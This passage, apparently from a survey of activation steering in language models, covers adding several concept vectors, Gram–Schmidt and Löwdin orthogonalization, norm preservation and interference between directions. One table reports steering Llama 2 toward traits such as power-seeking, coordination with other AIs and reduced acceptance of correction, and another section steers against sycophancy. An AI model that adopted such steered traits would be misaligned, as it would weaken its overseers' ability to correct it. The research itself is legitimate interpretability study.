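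There are fewer controls for the large models. A little-known author might have a poorly defined vector that overlaps with many others, and the model might also answer questions about that author less reliably, so the author's obscurity could cause both the overlap and the failure. Lu and colleagues say the relevant statistics are usually unavailable for large models' training data. However, Khandelwal and Pavlick selected well-known entities by their number of Wikidata links or IMDb votes, which could serve as a rough control for popularity. The model's confidence on each single question would be another useful control, since the model can get a question right by only a small margin.

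### An intervention that could decide the matter

Testing whether overlap causes the failures would require changing the overlap while keeping everything else the same. *When Less Language is More* (2025) comes close to this. It removed language-related components from models' middle layers, on the theory that these components interfere with reasoning, and reported better results on mathematics questions in several languages.

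A later paper, *Beyond Accuracy* (Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues, 2026), shows that such a result can mislead if answers in the wrong language count as correct. It tested 37 versions of this kind of intervention on Qwen2.5-7B. The version with the highest accuracy raised it from 62.8% to 65.8%, but the share of answers in the language of the question fell from 99.8% to 80.6%. The share of answers that were both correct and in the right language fell from 62.6% to 53.8%. The version that did best on this stricter measure removed a single direction and gained 1.6 points.

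Punglia and colleagues also found that a newly trained probe could still identify the language more than 99.7% of the time after they had completely removed the estimated language subspace. An intervention on overlap therefore requires checking that the overlap has changed and that the model still performs the original task.

One could change the angle directly in a trained model by tilting one concept's vector away from the other during a combined question, without changing its length. If overlap causes the errors, tilting the vectors apart should raise accuracy on questions with high CI, tilting them together should lower it on questions with low CI, and random tilts of the same size should do neither. But later layers are adapted to the old directions, so even a helpful change might reduce accuracy at first. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) studies how reducing interference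 between features makes interventions on one feature less likely to affect others, which could make this kind of test cleaner.

Changing the overlap during training would avoid much of this problem. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) measures how well a model's internal states preserve the structure of combined inputs. Adding this measure to the training objective improved performance on new combinations. It isn't a measure of overlap, so the result doesn't confirm the hypothesis of Lu and colleagues, but a similar experiment that changes the overlap could.

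For example, one could continue training a model with a penalty on the overlap between concepts in a random half of the high-CI pairs. The other half would get the same amount of training, but with the penalty applied to unrelated pairs. The training would include no combined questions for either group. Random selection would make the groups similar in popularity, difficulty and training data. If the model still answered the single questions equally well but made fewer mistakes on combinations from the first group, overlap would be a cause of the failures. If the angles changed without reducing the mistakes, CI would still be useful for finding hard questions, but not because overlap causes the failures.

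## Steering a model with several directions at once

To steer a model towards two concepts at once, researchers multiply two steering vectors by chosen strengths and add both to the residual stream:

h′ = h + αu + βv

Steering with two concept vectors at once tests whether a model represents a combination of concepts as a sum of their directions. If it does, the output should show both concepts, each about as strongly as when its vector is added alone.

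Adding two directions u and v, each with length 1 and strength 1, raises the projection onto u by 1 plus the cosine between them. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) compared vectors for five conversational tones in Llama-3.2-3B. The cosine was −0.45 between "concise" and "expert" and 0.46 between "casual" and "empathetic". At length 1 and strength 1, adding the first pair therefore raises the projection onto each vector by 0.55, and adding the second raises it by 1.46. Steering vectors also differ in length, by a factor of up to 2.8 in a related set of personality traits, so the longest one can dominate a sum.

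### Mixed results in 2024

Early attempts to steer models by adding vectors together gave conflicting results. In *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, Van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) steered Llama 2 7B Chat towards or away from five behaviours, including short-sightedness and wealth-seeking. They tried eight ways of merging the five vectors into one and called the results "largely unsuccessful", since only short-sightedness still changed substantially in the intended direction. Adding each vector at its own layer worked better. Short-sightedness and wealth-seeking then changed about as much as when each was steered alone, though two other behaviours were less stable.

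Part of the failure may come from how the vectors are scaled when they are combined. The mean of five vectors contains a fifth of each. Their sum contains each in full, but if the vectors are equally long, it is 2.2 times as long as a single vector when they are perpendicular and 3.9 times as long when their cosines are all 0.5. A steering strength that works for one vector can therefore be too weak for the mean and too strong for the sum.

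Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, had more success, steering the format and length of an answer together. They obtained a vector for an instruction such as "Provide the answer in JSON format" by comparing the model's states for the same requests with and without the instruction. For format, they adjusted the strength for each state, adding just enough of the vector to bring the state's component along it to the average for prompts that contain the instruction. This makes it harder to push a state too far.

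### Language and conciseness

Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, suspected that addition had failed because the layers and strengths were badly chosen. They tested four Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Their language vectors were the differences in mean activations between English and each of nine other languages. To get a conciseness vector, they compared 540 prompts with and without a request such as "Be concise".

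They first tried each vector alone at four layers and five strengths. Language steering worked best early in the model (layer 6 in Llama-3.1-8B), and conciseness steering worked best nearer the middle (layer 14). They then added both vectors in the same run, each at its own best layer.

Kang and colleagues measured success with three scores: the share of answers in the right language, their relevance, and how much shorter they were than unsteered answers. They combined the scores with a harmonic mean, which is low if any one score is low. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a harmonic mean of only 0.25, so a model that gives relevant answers in German without shortening them gets a low combined score.

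The two vectors often worked together, but on average they did worse than asking for a short answer in the target language. Results also varied a lot between languages. One listed success is a reply by Llama-3.1-8B to a question about vaccination and herd immunity. The reply is short and in German, but its grammar is poor and it leaves out herd immunity.

Conciseness, a third attribute, combined with language more reliably. Its vector was closer to perpendicular to the language vectors, with cosines near zero in most layers and slightly positive in later ones. Comparing languages, Kang and colleagues found that success tended to fall more when the cosine was further from zero. They describe this as preliminary support for the idea that vectors must be orthogonal to combine well.

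The evidence is weak, partly because the number of tokens a language needs could explain both the overlap and the lower scores. The overlap was greater for languages whose text splits into more tokens. The conciseness score is also based on token counts, compared with those of unsteered answers, which would normally be in English because the prompts are. An equally brief answer in one of these languages would therefore score lower even if the vectors didn't interfere. In addition, the overlap appears in layers after the ones where the vectors were added. Concept directions rotate between layers, so the overlap isn't the angle between the two vectors when they were added.

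### Two explanations for collapse

When adding several directions at once fails badly, the model produces repetitive nonsense. *GEMS* (Deng, 2026) attributes this to two separate causes: the additions push the model's states outside their usual range, and overlapping directions weaken each other.

Deng steered Qwen3.5-4B with vectors for empathy, accountability and a minimal style, whose pairwise cosine similarities were 0.74 to 0.87. Adding all three at each of 12 consecutive layers raised perplexity from 15 to 22 at a total strength of 0.05, to 100 at 0.1 and to about 80,000 at 0.3.

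To study the first cause, Deng measured the length of the residual vector at a steering strength of 0.5. The additions accumulated from layer to layer until the vector was 3.4 times its usual length. The probability of the most likely next token fell from 43% to 11%, so the prompt no longer determined the output as it normally would.

For the second cause, Deng measured the cosine between the model's final state and each steering vector. It was 0.64 to 0.66 when that vector was added alone, but 0.38 to 0.43 when all three were added. Deng attributes the drop to the part the vectors share, which accumulates and outweighs what is distinctive about each.

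However, simple geometry predicts a much smaller drop, because the sum of three equally long vectors with pairwise cosines of 0.8 still has a cosine of 0.93 with each. Later layers must have contributed to the drop, perhaps because the states were already so abnormal. The two causes may therefore be less independent than Deng suggests.

### Keeping the length fixed

*GEMS* counters the first cause with norm preservation, which changes a vector's direction but not its length. It changes only what the attention heads write at each layer. If this output has length n and direction a, the method replaces it with

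n(w₀a + w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + w₃e₃),

where e₁, e₂ and e₃ are steering directions of length 1, perpendicular to a and to each other. The squares of the four weights add up to 1, so by Pythagoras' theorem the new vector also has length n. With Deng's steering weights of 0.12, 0.08 and 0.04, w₀ is 0.989, and the output turns by less than 9 degrees. Steering is strongest at layer 14 and fades towards both ends of the 12 layers.

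Deng then removed parts of the method one at a time. The table shows how many of 50 grade-school mathematics problems the model solved, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Version | Problems solved | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 46 (92%) | 14.82 |
| Full method | 49 (98%) | 15.15 |
| Without making the vectors perpendicular | 46 (92%) | 15.49 |
| Equal strength in all 12 layers | 48 (96%) | 16.08 |
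| Applied to the whole layer's output | 2 (4%) | not reported |
| Plain addition | 2 (4%) | 25,173 |

Overlap between the vectors clearly didn't cause the collapse, because the model worked almost as well when they weren't made perpendicular. The difference was three problems out of 50, which could easily be chance. Deng concludes that preserving the norm and intervening in the right place are both essential.

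These results could also come from differences in how strongly each version steers the model. A layer's whole output usually has a much larger norm than its attention heads' output, so applying the same weights to the whole output changes the state far more. No version removes only norm preservation, and plain addition did much less damage at a strength of 0.05. A fairer comparison would match the amount of steering before measuring the damage.

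Correct solutions also don't show that all three directions affect the output, only that the model still works. To test that, Deng found the 50 tokens that each direction promoted most when added alone. When all three directions were added at once, the total probability of a direction's tokens rose on 58 to 88% of prompts, compared with an average of 48% for random vectors. The test covered six directions from two scenarios, and for two of the directions the average probability fell slightly even though it rose on most prompts. In sample outputs, the model wrote fluent text that drifted into jargon when the vectors were left overlapping, so making them perpendicular may still help preserve their separate effects.

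### What orthogonalization removes

*GEMS* makes the vectors perpendicular with Gram–Schmidt orthogonalization, a standard procedure. It keeps the first vector as it is, and from each later vector it subtracts that vector's projection onto the space spanned by the earlier ones. It then scales each result to length 1.

Suppose a toy space has coordinates for a quality shared by empathy and accountability, such as owning up to harm, and for what is specific to each. Empathy is (2, 1, 0) and accountability is (2, 0, 1), so their cosine is 4/5, or 0.8. If empathy comes first, it stays unchanged, and accountability becomes

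(2, 0, 1) − 0.8 × (2, 1, 0) = (0.4, −0.8, 1).

The resulting accountability vector is perpendicular to empathy, but it has lost four fifths of the shared quality and now steers against what is specific to empathy. If accountability comes first, it stays at (2, 0, 1) and empathy becomes (0.4, 1, −0.8). Both orders produce perpendicular vectors, but with different meanings. Deng treats the order as a setting that users can adjust. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) notes that a plain sum is the same in any order, which avoids this choice.

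Other methods also treat the vectors equally. *Symmetric orthogonalization and probabilistic weights in resource quantification* (2025) contrasts Gram–Schmidt with Löwdin's method, whose result doesn't depend on the order of the vectors. For two vectors of equal length, Löwdin's method rotates both away from each other by the same angle until they are perpendicular. In the example, this gives (2, 2, −1) and (2, −1, 2), up to length. Each keeps much of the shared quality but still steers away from the quality specific to the other concept.

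Ghasemi and colleagues instead take the part of the state that lies in the span of all the steering directions and rotate it towards a weighted sum of the desired ones, without changing its length. In three models with up to 8 billion parameters, this gave stronger and more balanced steering than plain addition. However, the rotation overwrites anything else that part of the state contained.

Another option, suggested by partial orthogonality, is to remove the shared direction from both vectors, which leaves the perpendicular vectors (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). One could then steer along these two and add the shared direction once, with its strength set separately. This would keep all three parts of the meaning, but it requires knowing the shared direction.

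### Setting amounts instead of adding

Simply adding a concept's direction shifts every state by the same amount, even if the concept is already strong in that state. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) instead sets each trait's reading to a target value, much as Stolfo and colleagues did for formats.

Setting overlapping traits one after another can undo the earlier settings. Suppose directions u and v have length 1 and a cosine of 0.8, and we want to move the readings from zero to 1 along u and −1 along v. Adding u gives the right reading along u but also a reading of 0.8 along v. To bring the reading along v to −1, we have to add −1.8v, which changes the reading along u from 1 to −0.44.

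Ogasawara and colleagues solve this by calculating the amounts of both traits jointly, which is equivalent to the inverse-of-G correction in the earlier two-concept example. They then rebuild the state with the desired amounts of u and v, so the order doesn't matter. They call this orthogonalization, but unlike Gram–Schmidt, it doesn't change the write directions, so they keep any meaning they share.

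They tested the method mainly on Llama 2 7B Chat, using multiple-choice questions about five traits. For each pair of traits, they measured how much the score for one varied when they changed the strength of the other. They ran this test both ways, and the table shows the average for each pair. Lower values mean less interference.

| Pair of traits | Cosine | Plain addition | Amounts set jointly |
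|---|---|---|---|
| power-seeking, coordination with other AIs | 0.87 | 1.71 | 0.90 |
| coordination, accepting correction | 0.81 | 1.82 | 1.08 |
| accepting correction, power-seeking | 0.75 | 2.11 | 1.29 |
| power-seeking, wealth-seeking | 0.73 | 1.12 | 0.51 |
| coordination, wealth-seeking | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| accepting correction, wealth-seeking | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.45 |
| wealth-seeking, short-sightedness | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.16 |

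When the directions are simply added, pairs with higher cosines tend to interfere more, though the sample is only seven pairs drawn from five traits. This evidence is more direct than the comparison between languages because it measures the effect of one trait on the other.

Setting the amounts jointly reduced interference for every pair but never eliminated it. Interference fell by the largest proportion for wealth-seeking and short-sightedness, which hardly overlap. Correcting for overlap can't explain that improvement, so much of the benefit probably comes from setting amounts instead of adding them.

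Warmth can be difficult to separate from sycophancy. Ogasawara and colleagues tried to make the model warm without being sycophantic. Without steering, it preferred the sycophantic answer to 85% of questions and the warm answer to 61.5%. Steering against sycophancy alone lowered these figures to 46% and 26.5%. When they also steered towards warmth, the sycophancy figure was 51.5% whether they simply added the two directions or set the amounts jointly. The warmth figure was 30% with simple addition and 43% with joint setting, both below the level without steering.

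They suspect that the examples used to compute the vectors are partly responsible, since hardly any were warm without also being sycophantic. This is the same confounding problem as in the image encoders, and using adapters to reduce overlap between the directions wouldn't solve it if the directions were estimated wrongly.

### Perpendicular directions can still interact

The directions for wealth-seeking and short-sightedness have a cosine of 0.03, yet steering with one still changed the score for the other. Perpendicular directions don't interfere at the layer where the vectors are added, but later layers can mix them.

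For example, suppose concept A has direction (1, 0), concept B has direction (0, 1), and the next layer adds the first coordinate to the second. The layer turns a state of (1, 1) into (1, 2). If we remove A first, the state is (0, 1), and the layer leaves it unchanged. Removing A therefore halves the B coordinate after the layer, even though the two directions are perpendicular.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found this kind of interaction in real models. They took two perpendicular directions that influenced the same behaviour and found that removing either one from the model's states made the other appear less strongly in later layers.

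They therefore proposed a stricter test, representational independence. Two directions pass if removing either one doesn't change the cosine between the model's state and the other direction at any layer tested. By penalizing such changes while searching for directions, they found some that hardly affected each other.

The test has limitations. Removing a direction shortens the state, which raises the state's cosine with every other direction even if nothing else changes. If the removed direction had a cosine of 0.3 with the state, the other cosines would rise by about 5%. The definition also covers only removal, so two directions that pass could still interfere when someone adds them to the state.

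Interactions with other concepts may also explain why a steering vector works on some inputs but not others. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, consider the change to a particular state that would produce a fluent output expressing the desired concept. A steering vector computed from many examples rarely matches this change exactly, and the difference contains parts of other concepts, which can help or hinder the desired one.

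Two vectors can therefore be equally well aligned with the ideal change and still have different effects. Gao and colleagues argue that one can estimate the size of the mismatch but not whether it will help, because different mixtures of concepts can produce the same vector. They found the predicted pattern across 100 concepts. Their account explains why steering is erratic, but it can't be used to predict which inputs will respond.

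### More than 800 vectors for writing code

Perpendicular vectors can have the same effect. One experiment used Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small model with 2,048 dimensions, and started with a vector that made it answer in Python code when added at layer 8. Gradient descent then optimized another vector to produce a similar state at layer 16, while a projection after every step kept it perpendicular to the first. Each later vector had to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. More than 800 of these vectors made the model write code, mostly in Python but sometimes in other languages.

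The new vectors had to be much longer than the original, about 20 compared with 7. Shortening some of them to 7 stopped them from producing code.

One possible explanation is that all the vectors contain a little of a single true code direction. The squared cosines between any direction and a set of mutually perpendicular vectors add up to at most 1, so if 800 vectors share the code direction equally, each has a cosine of at most 1/√800, or about 0.035, with it. A vector of length 20 would then have a component of at most about 0.7 along the code direction. That might be enough to produce the effect. If it is, the original vector, of length 7, needed a cosine of only 0.1 with the code direction.

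Steering with the mean of 20 such vectors returned the model to its usual kind of answer. That result contradicts the simplest version of this explanation, which predicts that the mean should also produce code because it contains as much of the shared direction as each vector does. The mean of 20 perpendicular vectors of length 20 has a length of 4.5, and multiplying it by √20 to restore the original length brought the code back. Total length apparently matters too, which suggests that the later layers respond nonlinearly.

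The model may have many separate directions for code and use whichever interferes least with the other concepts present. If so, common concepts should have more directions than rare ones. However, 800 directions seems far more than a model would need.

The vectors could also be artificial inputs that exploit quirks of the network and never occur in ordinary text. Their unusual length supports this, but they also worked on other prompts, which may count against it. Or each vector may promote a different token typical of code, after which the model continues with more code. Recording the model's states while it writes code normally would help decide between these explanations, because directions that the model itself uses should appear in those states.

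### Responding to a sum and forming one

Successful steering with two vectors shows that a model's later layers can respond to a sum of directions, but not that the model forms such a sum itself when prompted for both behaviours. The model might represent "a short answer in German" partly along a separate direction, and the sum of the German and conciseness vectors might be close enough to have the same effect. The code vectors show that adding any of many different vectors can lead to similar behaviour.

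One could test this by giving the model the same request in four versions: with no extra instruction, with a request for German, with a request for brevity, and with both. Call the resulting states h₀, h_G, h_B and h_GB. If the model adds the two concepts, then

h_GB − h₀ = (h_G − h₀) + (h_B − h₀).

Suppose separate requests for a short answer and a German answer change the model's state by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), while a request for both changes it by (0.6, 0.6, 1). Adding the sum of the separate changes, (1, 1, 0), might still produce a short German answer, but the model represents the combination differently when it reads the joint request. Removing the third component during the joint request would show whether the model relies on that component.
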